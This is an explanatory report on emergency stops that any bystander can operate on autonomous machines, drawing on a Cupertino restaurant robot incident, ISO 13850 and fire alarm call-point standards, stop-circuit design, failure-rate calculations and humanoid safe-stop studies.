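# Emergency stops that any bystander can operate on autonomous machines

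## What a publicly operable stop is and how one works

A publicly operable stop is a control that lets anyone present halt a machine without training, an account, a key or permission. The red button beside an escalator is a familiar example. Robots, driverless vehicles and other autonomous machines now move through restaurants, shops and streets, close to bystanders, who neither operate the machines nor chose to use them. The emergency stop on these machines is triggered by a single human action and overrides every other command. It was developed in factories, where the person pressing it is usually a worker who knows the machine. A stop for bystanders also has to work for people who may never have seen the machine before.

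The difficulty came up on a small scale in early 2026 at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, where a humanoid robot dances for customers. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute video in which the robot slaps a table and sends chopsticks and sauce flying while customers laugh and film. One employee tries and fails to pull it away. Two more take hold, and the robot keeps marching in place between them until staff deactivate it and it freezes mid-dance. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, adds that all three had to duck its arms, and that the first employee held it from behind while trying to open its control app. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, also describes her using her phone, "apparently" looking for the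 controls. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* instead says the staff fumbled with a remote control, so it is unclear which device they tried to use.

The cause is clearer. By the time the video spread in March, a few weeks after the event, an employee had told the Mercury News that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. Haidilao told NBC News that staff had brought the robot closer to a table at a guest's request and that the tight space affected its movement, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. KTVU left open whether a software fault played a part. The company has an interest in denying one, but the employee's account also suggests there was none. Together, the two accounts describe a working robot that ran the wrong program too close to a table. The employee said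 the only consequence was some spilled sauce.

Nobody has established whether the robot had an emergency stop within reach. The American Bazaar, citing TechCrunch, reports that it was apparently an AgiBot X2 and may have a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. If so, AgiBot's 2025 manual gives two ways to stop it. The operator can press three buttons at once on a PlayStation 5 controller, or tap a button in the phone app and confirm on a second screen. Either way, the joints lose their force and the robot, which is 1.31 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, sinks to the floor. The robot in the video froze instead. That looks more like a mode that locks the joints, or the end of the routine, than an emergency stop, though the staff had it by a strap at the neck and could have been holding up a limp machine. Three people may well have ended the episode without finding the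 emergency stop.

Having to press three buttons at once and then confirm on a screen is a sensible way to avoid dropping an expensive robot by mistake, but no diner could have used those controls.

### From a press to a reset

A stop is a chain of events that begins with a person noticing the danger, reaching the control and pressing it. Danger is harder to notice when the machine is there to entertain, and the customers in Cupertino evidently took the flailing for part of the show. How easily someone can reach the control depends on where it is. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, written for the company's four-legged RBQ robot, shows a push button on the machine's rear, which is fine for someone walking behind it but awkward for someone it has backed against a wall. A button on a wall stays in one place and keeps the person pressing it out of the robot's way, but it may be forty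 metres from the robot.

The signal then has to reach the stop logic, the part that receives it and blocks other commands. Inside a machine, the signal may need only a short wire, and engineers can design the circuit so that a cut wire also triggers the stop. A handheld controller adds a radio link and a battery. AgiBot warns that a controller low on charge may fail to switch the robot's mode, which its emergency stop has to do. On the RBQ, pressing the stop puts every joint into a state of high damping, in which the leg resists outside force but doesn't respond to movement commands. AgiBot also ranks the ordinary sources of commands, with the controller above the app and the app above voice. A diner shouting "stop" would have been using the lowest-ranked source, and in the software version the manual covers, the robot receives speech only through an external microphone that someone has to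 connect and pair.

The machine stops when its brakes engage or its power is cut, in one of several combinations that the standards class as stop categories. Rainbow Robotics tells users to assume the robot will travel up to about a metre before stopping on flat ground, and farther on slopes or uneven floors. Any earlier delay adds to that distance. The X2 can walk at 1.5 metres per second, so each second between someone noticing a problem and the joints responding can add 1.5 metres, which is more than the one-metre clear radius that AgiBot recommends around the robot.

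After halting, the machine must reach and stay in a safe state, meaning one in which it does no further harm. For a wheeled cart carrying trays, standing still is usually enough. A humanoid falls when it loses power, and AgiBot tells users to keep the robot in a protective frame when they use the stop. Someone responsible must then learn that the machine has stopped, because it may be blocking a doorway or pinning a foot. The RBQ has an on-screen indicator marked EMERGENCY, but the indicator only alerts people who are looking at the screen.

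The last step is a reset, the deliberate act that clears the stop. A reset should permit a restart without causing one. The Rainbow Robotics procedure separates the two by having the user move people and animals at least two metres away, twist the button to release it, return the robot to its starting pose by hand, re-initialise it, and check that the warning has cleared before resuming. On the X2, a single two-button press cancels the stop and puts the robot into a mode that holds its joints in position, so clearing the stop also powers the machine. That may be tolerable with a trained operator watching, but not with a child still sitting on the robot.

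Up to the moment of the halt, every link needs the one before it, so the chance that a needed stop happens is a product:

$$P(\text{stop}) = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{reach}} \times p_{\text{press}} \times p_{\text{signal}} \times p_{\text{logic}} \times p_{\text{brake}}$$

Each term is the chance that the link works given that the earlier ones did. If, for illustration, each term is 0.95, the product is about 0.74, so more than a quarter of needed stops fail even though no single link looks weak. If instead the three human links are each 0.8 and the electronics never fail, the product is about 0.51, and better wiring cannot raise it.

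### Missed stops and false stops

A missed stop is one that was needed but did not happen, because nobody triggered it or because the mechanism failed. A false stop is one that happened but was not needed, whether through mischief, a mistake, an attack or a fault. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running systems, makes the same distinction for the escalator button, using the terms non-activation and wrongful activation. Those terms cover what people do with the button, while missed and false stops also include faults such as a broken wire that keeps a press from registering or one that halts the machine when nobody is near it.

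Making a button easier to use tends to reduce missed stops and increase false ones. Take a delivery robot that crosses a shopping arcade all day with its stop button under a hinged lid. Say that it needs stopping ten times a year, and that there are 100,000 other occasions on which someone passes close enough to press for no good reason. With the lid on, people press on five of the ten dangerous occasions and on one in 10,000 of the harmless ones. The owner then takes the lid off. Now people press on eight of the ten, and on one in 1,000 of the rest. (All of these figures are invented, and the mechanism is assumed to work every time.)

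| | Missed stops a year | False stops a year | Share of presses that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lid | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Without lid | 2 | 100 | 7% |

Removing the lid made the stop easier to press for both frightened shoppers and bored teenagers. False stops increased by a much larger number than necessary ones because harmless occasions are far more common than dangerous ones. The same would be true of almost any machine safe enough to put in a shopping arcade. A public stop can therefore work well even if nearly every press is unnecessary.

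Here the owner has three fewer missed stops but ninety more false ones, which is worthwhile if a missed stop is more than thirty times as bad as a false one. That seems likely for a tray carrier, since a false stop merely leaves it standing still, while a missed one could mean a crushed foot. False stops are worse when stopping the machine is itself dangerous. Perez observes that an unwarranted press can injure people on an escalator because the stop takes effect immediately, and a humanoid that collapses when its joints lose force poses a similar danger to anyone standing beside it.

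Some improvements, such as a more reliable signal path, reduce missed stops without making pranks easier. The conflict between preventing missed stops and preventing misuse is greatest in the steps that depend on a person, because the designer cannot know in advance who will reach for the button or why.

### Messages to people and commands to machines

The fire alarm and the industrial emergency stop are older devices that serve as models for a stop anyone can use. A fire alarm alerts people but does not put out the fire. Someone operates a manual call point on the wall (a pull station, in the United States), sirens sound, and people decide whether to leave, investigate or ignore the alarm. An industrial emergency stop acts directly on the machine. When a worker presses it, it overrides whatever the machine was doing, and nobody else has to hear a warning, believe it or agree to the stop.

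That difference determines what a false activation damages. Each false fire alarm gives the occupants a reason to doubt the next, and the system depends on their response. An emergency stop still works as well after a hundred false presses, but the owner may lose patience and put the lid back on or move the button out of sight. Staff who receive a message can also check it before they act, which filters out some mischief but delays the response. A direct stop leaves no time for checking, so any judgement has to come from the person at the button.

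A publicly operable stop lets any stranger halt a machine without anyone reviewing the decision. It combines the open access of a fire alarm with the direct effect of a factory emergency stop. A train's passenger alarm comes close, but it may alert the driver instead of braking directly.

Perez's comparison of stopping systems suggests where the combination will be easy or hard. He treats the escalator as the simple case, because the hazard is visible, the button is easy to understand and stopping does little harm. A process plant has to shut down in sequence, and stopping one train on a railway affects others. A robot waiter on wheels is much like the escalator. A walking robot needs a shutdown sequence, though a simpler one than the plant's, because it should sit or crouch before it loses power. A fleet of driverless cars on a busy road starts to resemble the railway.

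Two other functions are often called "stops" but give a bystander no control over the machine. One is the protective stop, which the machine's own safety sensors trigger, as when the RBQ stops automatically on detecting a fall. A protective stop doesn't depend on a person noticing the danger, but it covers only what the sensors detect and what the designers counted as dangerous. The basic X2 has a colour camera but lacks the laser scanner and depth camera fitted to the more expensive Ultra version. Whatever sensors the Cupertino robot had, it kept dancing after it hit a table.

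The other is a maker's remote shutdown, in which the manufacturer or fleet operator halts machines over a network. It can stop a machine that nobody dares approach. But it requires someone at the far end who knows about the problem, has the authority to act and has a working connection, and a person with a sleeve caught in a robot's arm can supply none of these. A remote shutdown can also stop more than it needs to. Perez recounts how the United States government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

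The law does little to separate these functions. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", wording that a button locked in a manager's office might satisfy. Perez points out that such provisions rarely specify who may stop the system or what counts as a safe state.

### What there is to go on

Few trials have directly tested public stops on autonomous machines, so most of the evidence comes from related fields. Engineering standards record what specialists agree a stop must do, but they do not measure whether a stranger will press it. Tests on machines can measure stopping distances and detect lost signals, but they do not show how a frightened person will act. Experiments on people can study this, though the participants are usually volunteers who know they are in a study. Fire alarms, escalators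 and trains provide evidence from decades of use by the general public, which no laboratory can match, but none of this equipment moves around freely. Security failures prove that an attacker can abuse a stop channel, but not how often this will happen. Manuals such as AgiBot's show which stops makers have installed, but not whether they work in a crowded dining room.

Perez has the broadest count of stops in AI incidents. He had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported cases of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. They found no stop in about 80 percent of the 1,213 cases he retained. In cases of physical harm where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity rather than legal authority, which gives some support for working on the hardware. However, the 80 percent figure is a poor guide to how well stops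 perform, because a collection of harms leaves out the times when someone pressed a stop soon enough to prevent harm. The count also covers all kinds of AI systems, most of which have no body to halt.

A direct trial would have the same gap. A machine can log every press, so an operator who fitted public buttons to a fleet would soon have a good count of false stops. But the log would not show missed stops. People learn of those when someone is hurt and reports it or, as in Cupertino, when a customer happens to be filming.

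## What engineering standards ask of emergency stops and fire alarm call points

Detailed engineering standards cover both factory emergency stops and fire alarm call points. Machine builders wrote the emergency stop standards mainly for workers, and fire engineers wrote the call point standards for anyone in the building. Designers of a publicly operable stop can borrow from both, but the two sets of standards conflict on labels, covers and how to handle broken wires.

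The main standard for emergency stops on machines is *Safety of machinery* (2015) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), usually called ISO 13850. ISO opened a periodic review of it in October 2025, but the 2015 edition is still current. It applies to every machine except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Where a standard for one kind of machine differs from ISO 13850, the more specific standard takes precedence. IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers the electrical details. Its current text, IEC (2021), combines the sixth edition with a later amendment. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026) covers the button itself and replaced a 1997 edition in February 2026.

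### Pressing, resetting and restarting

Under ISO 13850, a single human action must start the emergency stop. The AgiBot X2's phone app doesn't meet this requirement because it has a second confirmation screen. The stop must also be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it may not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person. For example, if a robot arm has closed on someone's sleeve, cutting the power could leave the arm closed.

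Emergency stops must always be available, which rules out some plausible designs. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), a guidance note from an expert group on machinery law, rejects the "flap stop" found on some bench drills. This is a red button on a hinged yellow flap that, when pressed, pushes the ordinary stop button underneath. If someone leaves the flap open, there is nothing to hit. Touchscreens are unsuitable for a similar reason. In Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024), three specialists from the sensor maker Sick point out that a screen can lose power or be reprogrammed, and that it has no electrical contact for a finger to force open.

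Once someone presses the button, it must latch, meaning the stop stays in force until someone deliberately releases the same button. No start command may take effect in the meantime. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The X2's cancel command comes close to doing so. The instructions must also tell users to inspect the machine before releasing the button, to find out why someone pressed it.

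The ISO standard doesn't limit who may release the button. This causes little trouble in a factory, but in a shopping arcade the teenager who pressed the button can also release it. A key would prevent that, but the standard advises against buttons that need one. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a company that makes emergency stop buttons, explains that someone may leave the key in the button and the next person to hit it may injure a hand. IDEC suggests padlocks instead, so that each worker inside a danger zone can lock the pressed button and keep the key, but shoppers don't carry padlocks. A public machine therefore has to control who can restart it, for example by requiring a staff key or code, even though anyone can release the button.

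Another clause, which may matter more to bystanders than any of these, requires the designer to ensure that nobody needs to consider the consequences before pressing the stop. The machine has to stop without creating additional hazards and without further action from anyone, so a humanoid that collapses when it stops does not meet the requirement.

How the machine stops depends on its stop category. Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately, for example by opening a switch, disengaging a clutch or electronically preventing the motor from producing torque. Category 1 brakes under power and removes the power once the machine has stopped. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* explains that category 2 also brakes under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them through a risk assessment. Code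 of China's *Safety of machinery*, an English version of the Chinese national standard with the same wording, adds that a category 0 stop may need extra brakes.

Trade articles make opposite errors about how emergency stops work. Control Design's *The fine art of the emergency stop* (2024) says that an emergency stop never involves a controlled stop, while the magazine's article on stop categories puts emergency stops in category 1. An engineer who followed the first article would design a walking robot's emergency stop to cut power to its legs immediately, even in mid-stride.

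The standard also lets designers use an emergency stop only to supplement guards, sensors and safe design, not to replace them. The Sick specialists quote the American standard ANSI B11.19, according to which an emergency stop "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard", because someone has to react first. According to the European Commission's note, pressure mats, light curtains and laser scanners are protective devices, and a machine that has them still needs an emergency stop. A restaurant therefore cannot use a red button on a robot's back to justify letting the robot swing its arms within reach of diners.

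### Finding the button and knowing what it is

The button must be red and, where practicable, any background yellow. Hand-operated buttons should sit between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. They belong at each operator's station, unless the risk assessment shows otherwise, and anywhere else it shows a need, such as entrances and exits. The standard comes closest to covering bystanders in a requirement, quoted by IDEC, that the operator "and others who could need to actuate them" can reach the buttons directly and press them without danger.

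When a machine has handheld or wireless controls, at least one emergency stop must remain permanently available on the machine itself. AgiBot's manual lists only a controller and an app. People could also mistake a red button on a disconnected controller for a working one, so the manufacturer must cover inactive buttons, provide proper storage for the controller, or use a button that changes colour when it is live. The 2026 IEC edition adds requirements for buttons that use a light to show whether they are active.

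ISO 13850 recommends against words on the button or its yellow background. The Sick specialists present this as a ban, but Geoffrey Peckham, writing in In Compliance Magazine in 2015, points out that the text uses "should" rather than "shall", which makes it advice. Manufacturers are free to print EMERGENCY STOP on the yellow plate, and some do, though in Europe they may have to translate it. If a symbol is necessary, it must be a standard one, which Peckham considers abstract. He prefers a green safety sign that ISO registered in 2011 for marking the location of emergency stops. His company sells safety signs, but his criticism of the symbol seems fair.

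IDEC bases the advice on the fact that workers speak many languages and may hesitate when they see words they cannot read. Even people who can read the words are "expected" to respond faster to the colours alone. IDEC cites no measurements to support this argument, which also assumes that people have learned what red on yellow means. The same standard advises designers not to rely on text or prior knowledge when they mark which machines a button controls, but a stranger would need prior knowledge to understand the colour code. Someone who has never worked in a factory may recognise the button from escalators, or may mistake it for a doorbell or part of the robot's costume. A large STOP on a separate sign beside the yellow plate would help that person without going against the advice, which covers only the button and its background.

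The IEC describes its standards as expressing, as nearly as possible, "an international consensus of opinion" among its national committees. That consensus is strong support for many of these rules, because the committees draw on long experience of factories, but it is weaker support for a rule about what strangers understand. A device can pass the button standard's tests for hammer blows, shocks, vibration and repeated operation without any member of the public having tried to find it.

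### How a two-channel stop circuit works

A common emergency stop design uses two electrical paths, or channels, so that pressing the button still works if one of them fails. The button has two normally closed contacts, and current flows through both until someone presses it. Both connect to one safety relay, which compares the channels and controls two contactors, the heavy switches that feed the motor. The contactors sit one after the other in the supply line, so opening either one cuts the power.

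When someone presses the button, both contacts open and cut the current on both of the safety relay's channels. In a category 0 stop, the relay then releases both contactors, whose springs pull them open, and the motor loses power. In a category 1 stop, the relay first signals the motor drive to brake, then opens the contactors after a set time. The button stays latched until someone twists it back. The relay then checks that both channels have opened and closed again and that both contactors opened. It accepts a separate restart command only after these checks pass.

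A surge of current can melt a contact's surface and weld it shut. If the button relied on a spring to separate its contacts, a weld could hold them together and pressing the button would do nothing. The button standard therefore requires direct opening action. Rigid parts carry the button's movement to the contact and force it open, so a harder push puts more force on the weld.

A spring opens each contactor, but it can fail to do so if the contacts weld together. Pressing the emergency stop still stops the motor if one contactor welds, because the other opens. Each contactor also has a small auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that signals its position to the safety relay. If one contactor is stuck, the relay blocks the restart until someone repairs it. But this check happens only when the contactors are supposed to open. On a machine that runs for months without a stop,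 both contactors could weld, one after the other, without anyone noticing.

A crushed cable can short-circuit the two wires on either side of a button contact, so that current flows around the contact even when it is open. When someone presses the button, the other channel still stops the machine. The relay compares the two channels, which is called cross-monitoring, and prevents a restart because they don't match. If the cable instead joins one channel to the other, the relay can detect the fault before anyone presses the button. It sends brief test pulses down each channel at different times and stops the machine if a pulse appears on the wrong channel. The pulses can't reveal a short across a single contact, because they pass through a closed contact whether or not it is shorted.

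The circuit is fail-safe because a cut wire stops the current in that channel, just as pressing the button does, and the machine halts.

These safeguards all miss one mechanical fault. The contacts sit in a plastic block clipped to the back of the button, and the block can fall off. In his Control Design article on the emergency stop, Jeremy Pollard says the relay's test signal detects this. It can do so only if the block contains an extra contact that opens when the block comes loose. If an ordinary block falls off, both its contacts stay closed, so both channels appear healthy and pressing the button doesn't stop the machine.

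Two channels are more than the minimum. ISO 13850 requires at least performance level c or safety integrity level 1, on scales that grade how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. The safety relay maker Wieland Electric lists a single-channel emergency stop at level c in its manual. A cheap robot could therefore comply with one contact and no cross-monitoring.

### Fire alarm call points

Fire codes are written for people with no training, and they limit how far those people must walk to reach a call point. NFPA 72, the American fire alarm code, requires a pull station within 5 feet (1.5 metres) of each exit doorway on a floor, and more wherever someone would otherwise have to travel over 200 feet (61 metres) to reach one. The handle must be between 42 and 48 inches (1.07 and 1.22 metres) from the floor. BS 5839-1, the British code of practice (latest edition 2025), recommends a height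 of about 1.4 metres and a maximum walk of 45 metres. The recommended maximum drops to 25 metres where many occupants have limited mobility or a fire could grow quickly.

These distances suit a fire, which people usually leave behind as they head for an exit, but they are far too long for a robot's emergency stop. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, 45 metres takes 32 seconds, and someone with a trapped foot can't walk at all. The method of measuring from where the person will be, along the route they will actually take, is still useful.

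EN 54-11, the European product standard for call points, covers two designs. With type A, breaking or displacing a thin pane is enough to raise the alarm. With type B, the person must break the pane and then operate a control behind it. British practice is to use type A. American pull stations may need one action or two, and the double-action kind typically requires the user to push or lift one part before pulling another. Type A matches the single action that an emergency stop needs. Type B would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, because someone could break the pane, think that was enough and leave.

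Fire and machine standards take nearly opposite positions on covers. BS 5839-1 recommends a hinged protective cover over call points, which the user lifts before pressing, and NFPA 72 permits listed covers over single- and double-action stations. For emergency stops, IDEC explains that the standards did not permit protective shrouds (raised collars around the button) on equipment such as machine tools until the 2015 revision of ISO 13850. Shrouds are now allowed only when nothing else will prevent accidental presses. The European Commission's note is stricter, treating a full collar as unacceptable in principle, although a manufacturer may show by testing that a particular one leaves the button accessible.

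The machine standard's preferred remedy is a better location, for example away from heavily trafficked areas. This does not work for a public stop, which has to be where people are. The lid on the delivery robot's button would find support among fire engineers but very little among machine builders. Fire engineers accept the extra movement because one unnecessary press can empty a building. Stopping a slow cart has no such consequence, so the machine builders' rule suits it better.

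Call points also carry more explanation than emergency stops. EN 54-11 calls for a pictogram of a burning building on the front and marks showing where to press, while American stations are commonly marked FIRE and PULL DOWN in large letters. Fire engineers evidently do not expect colour alone to be enough for the public. Call points also differ in how they are reset, as staff generally need a key or tool. People raising the alarm in a hurry do not strike the key slot, so the objection to keys on emergency stops is weaker here.

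Fire alarm call points are tested regularly. BS 5839-1 calls for the building's user to operate one call point every week, choosing a different one each time. In a building with 150 call points, this would test each one only once in almost three years, so a technician also tests them all annually. NFPA 72 likewise requires a yearly test of each pull station, with a visual inspection every six months. EN 54-11 makes testing easier by requiring a way to test the call point without breaking the pane.

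### What a cut wire should do

Fire alarm engineers seldom use fail-safe circuits for call points. In a conventional supervised circuit, the control panel sends a small current along a pair of wires to a resistor at the far end. Operating a call point connects the wires to each other, directly or through a smaller resistor, and the current rises. If someone cuts a wire, the current falls to zero. The panel can distinguish this from both the normal state and an alarm, so it reports a fault without sounding the sirens.

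| | Fail-safe stop circuit | Supervised alarm circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal state | Current flows through closed contacts | A small current flows through the end resistor |
| Someone presses | Current stops | Current rises |
| A wire breaks | The machine stops, as if someone had pressed | The panel shows a fault and the sirens stay silent |
| Until the repair | The machine stands still | Call points beyond the break may not work |
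| Resulting error | A false stop | Possibly a missed alarm |

Factories chose fail-safe circuits because a stopped machine is usually harmless, and a manager losing production has good reason to repair the broken wire. Buildings have no similarly harmless default, since a false alarm from a damaged cable would make everyone leave for nothing and trust the next alarm less. A fire alarm also needs power to work, so designers give it batteries and monitoring instead of treating a loss of power as an alarm.

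Supervision helps only if staff respond when the panel shows a fault. Suppose a break occurs once in ten years. If the circuit is supervised and staff repair the break within 24 hours, the circuit is out of action about 0.03 percent of the time. If it is unsupervised and tested once a year, the break goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the circuit is out of action about 5 percent of the time. Many larger fire systems reduce the risk further by running the wiring in a loop that the panel can feed from both ends, so a single break leaves every call point connected.

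The factory's choice is clearly better for a button mounted on a slow wheeled robot, because the wire is short, breaks should be rare, and a false stop only leaves a cart standing in a corridor. The better option is less obvious for a wall button that controls a whole zone through a long cable, because one break would halt every robot in the zone at once.

### How often a rarely used button fails

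Neither kind of circuit can reveal every fault, and a public button may go months without anyone pressing it. The chance that it fails when someone finally does depends on how often hidden faults arise and how long they stay hidden. Let $\lambda$ be the number of dangerous undetected failures per hour and $T$ the hours between tests. Shortly after a successful test the button almost certainly works. After $t$ hours, the chance that it has failed is about $\lambda t$, as long as that number is small. If an emergency is equally likely at any time, the average chance of failure is

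$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.000001 per hour, or one failure in a million hours, yearly tests (every 8,760 hours) give a failure probability of 0.0044, or about one failure in 230 emergencies. Daily tests give 0.000012, or one in 83,000. In a fleet of 1,000 robots with yearly tests, about four buttons would not work on an average day. If the owner tested them all on the same date, nearly nine would not work the day before the next test.

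A second channel helps because both have to fail. If they fail independently, the chance that both are dead after $t$ hours is $(\lambda t)^2$, and the average over the interval is $(\lambda T)^2/3$. With yearly tests this is 0.000026, which looks like a 170-fold improvement. But some events disable both channels together, such as water in the housing or the contact block falling off. Engineers call this common-cause failure and assign it a share of all failures, $\beta$:

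$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{\left((1-\beta)\lambda T\right)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

If $\beta$ is 5 percent, an assumed but unremarkable value, the results are as follows.

| | Yearly tests | Daily tests |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.000012 |
| Two independent channels | 0.000026 | 0.0000000002 |
| Two channels, 5% common cause | 0.00024 | 0.0000006 |

With two channels tested once a year, common-cause failures account for nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so a third channel would add little. One channel tested every day is about twenty times more reliable than two channels tested once a year. For a restaurant robot, having a staff member press the stop button each day before opening may be the cheapest safety improvement available.

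The test has to exercise everything that a real press would. Electronic self-tests check the wiring every few moments, but they can miss a loose contact block, a jammed button or a robot costume covering the button, so someone has to push it and watch the machine stop. The weekly fire alarm test exercises the panel and sirens every time but an individual call point perhaps only once a year. If they all fail at the same rate, the call point is about fifty times more likely than the panel or sirens to be broken when someone needs it.

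The example's failure rate may also be too optimistic, since it is at the low end of the ranges for both performance level c (one to three dangerous failures per million hours) and safety integrity level 1 (one to ten). At ten per million hours, a single channel tested yearly would fail in about one in 23 emergencies and could still meet the minimum. ISO 13849-1, which defines performance levels, is geared towards stationary machinery, although *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), notes that the standard expressly covers mobile machines too.

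Manufacturers usually estimate a button's reliability by pressing samples until they fail. This gives them B10D, the number of presses by which 10 percent of devices have failed dangerously. Engineers divide B10D by a tenth of the presses per year to get the average time to failure in years. A button with a B10D of 100,000 that people press ten times a year would then last 100,000 years on average. A button in a shopping arcade will not last that long, because spilled drinks, corrosion and chewing gum affect it whether or not anyone presses it. ISO 13849-1 limits this overestimate by capping the credited time at 100 years per channel for most designs. That is equivalent to about 1.1 failures per million hours, close to the rate in the example.

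Even so, the electronics of a public stop are likely to be more reliable than the people who have to press it. If one shopper in five fails to press, as in the earlier illustration, that failure rate is more than forty times that of a single channel tested yearly. ISO 13850 sets no minimum for how reliably people press the button.

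## Where a stopped machine should come to rest

Cutting the power makes most factory machines safe, but it can drop a walking robot on the person beside it, let a parked vehicle roll away or leave a robot arm clamped on someone's hand. A stranger at the button can't know which kind of machine it is, so the designer has to choose the safe state in advance.

### Wheels, slopes and the Lac-Mégantic train

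A wheeled robot on a level floor is the easiest case, because it stays upright without power. Dexmate, a Californian company, builds robots with long arms on wheeled bases and puts the battery and electronics at the bottom. "It will not fall," its co-founder says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. This is the maker's own claim, but it is consistent with the physics on flat ground.

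Stopping a machine safely is harder on a slope. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a remotely operated robot weighing about 140 kilograms. One of the robot's stops cuts power to the wheels so that people can push it around, which is useful on a competition floor. But on a wheelchair ramp that rises one metre in twelve, gravity would pull the robot downhill with about 114 newtons, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms. If friction were negligible, it would reach nearly 3 metres per second after five metres.

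The usual remedy is a brake that a spring clamps shut and an electromagnet holds open, so that the brake closes when the power fails. A crude oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 had the opposite arrangement. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, an engineer parked the train on a slope and set the hand brakes on seven vehicles. He left the lead locomotive running, and its compressor kept up the pressure in the locomotives' air brakes.

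That locomotive caught fire after he left. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, in line with the railway's instructions, then put out the fire and left. With the compressor off, air leaked slowly from the brakes, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour (105 kilometres per hour), derailed in the town centre and killed 47 people.

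The investigators calculated that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly 26. The engineer had set seven and tested them while the air brakes were still on, which hid the shortfall. The firefighters then switched off the burning engine to make it safe, as most people would, and the train didn't move until everyone who might have noticed had left. A delivery robot could have the same hidden weakness if its owner tests the stop button only on a flat floor. Someone should also press it on the steepest slope of the robot's route, leave the power off and check that the robot stays put.

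### Humanoids and the fail-passive gap

Some humanoid robots now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warns in Mint that one without power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers say they know of no humanoid that has killed or seriously hurt anyone.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, published in August 2026, four Siemens engineers (Ding, Cui and colleagues) try to fit humanoid robots into the ordinary rules of machine safety. They call the main obstacle the fail-passive gap. The standards assume that a machine is safe once it has no power and stays safe without energy or computation. A walking robot stays upright only while its software keeps correcting its balance, so cutting the power creates a hazard. No certified alternative exists yet.

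The team had a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, carry a small cube between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain guarded the open side. Both the curtain and an emergency stop button fed a safety-rated controller, which sent the stop command to the robot by radio. A program on the robot's computer received the command and signalled the walking software to halt.

The engineers' stop function, SF-1, requires the robot to reach a stable, balanced standstill whenever someone breaks the light curtain or presses the button. The robot must then stay there until someone resets it by hand. It must also stand still if the radio link fails. The engineers chose balanced standing because a collapse would be a new danger. Even a controlled halt can topple a robot if it brakes too sharply. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the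 step before stopping.

| Stage of the stop | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Controller's input registers the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio link delivers the command | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, which corresponds to the radio link's usual delay. With the 192 milliseconds that the system allows before it treats the link as lost, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, someone could cover almost 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the cell's 1.5-metre width.

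Apart from these timings, the study reports results only for lost communication, although the plan also included trials in which someone pressed the button while the robot walked or handled the cube. The engineers broke the link in four ways, for example by disconnecting an antenna or stopping the safety controller, and tried each three times. The robot reached a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging, but a robot that fell in 22 percent of stops would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all twelve trials. A later study will have to provide reliability figures and stopping distances at different speeds.

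The sensors and the safety controller can go through ordinary certification. In a Siemens reference system for conventional machines, two contactors cut the power, and the whole chain has a calculated rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. On the humanoid, the receiving program and the walking software replace the contactors. Nobody has established a failure rate for either, and the robot's computer is not safety-rated, so the complete stop has no known failure rate.

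The engineers tentatively liken the robot's stop to category 1, but the robot keeps its power on to stay upright. That looks more like category 2, which ISO 13850 does not accept for an emergency stop.

### Stopping upright, or going down

Whether a humanoid can stop upright depends on what it was doing. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained software to halt a simulated G1 robot and tested it from 179,650 starting poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement. The robot stopped without falling in 96.4 percent of the tests. The success rate stayed above 94 percent at speeds below 2 metres per second and dropped off between 2 and 3.

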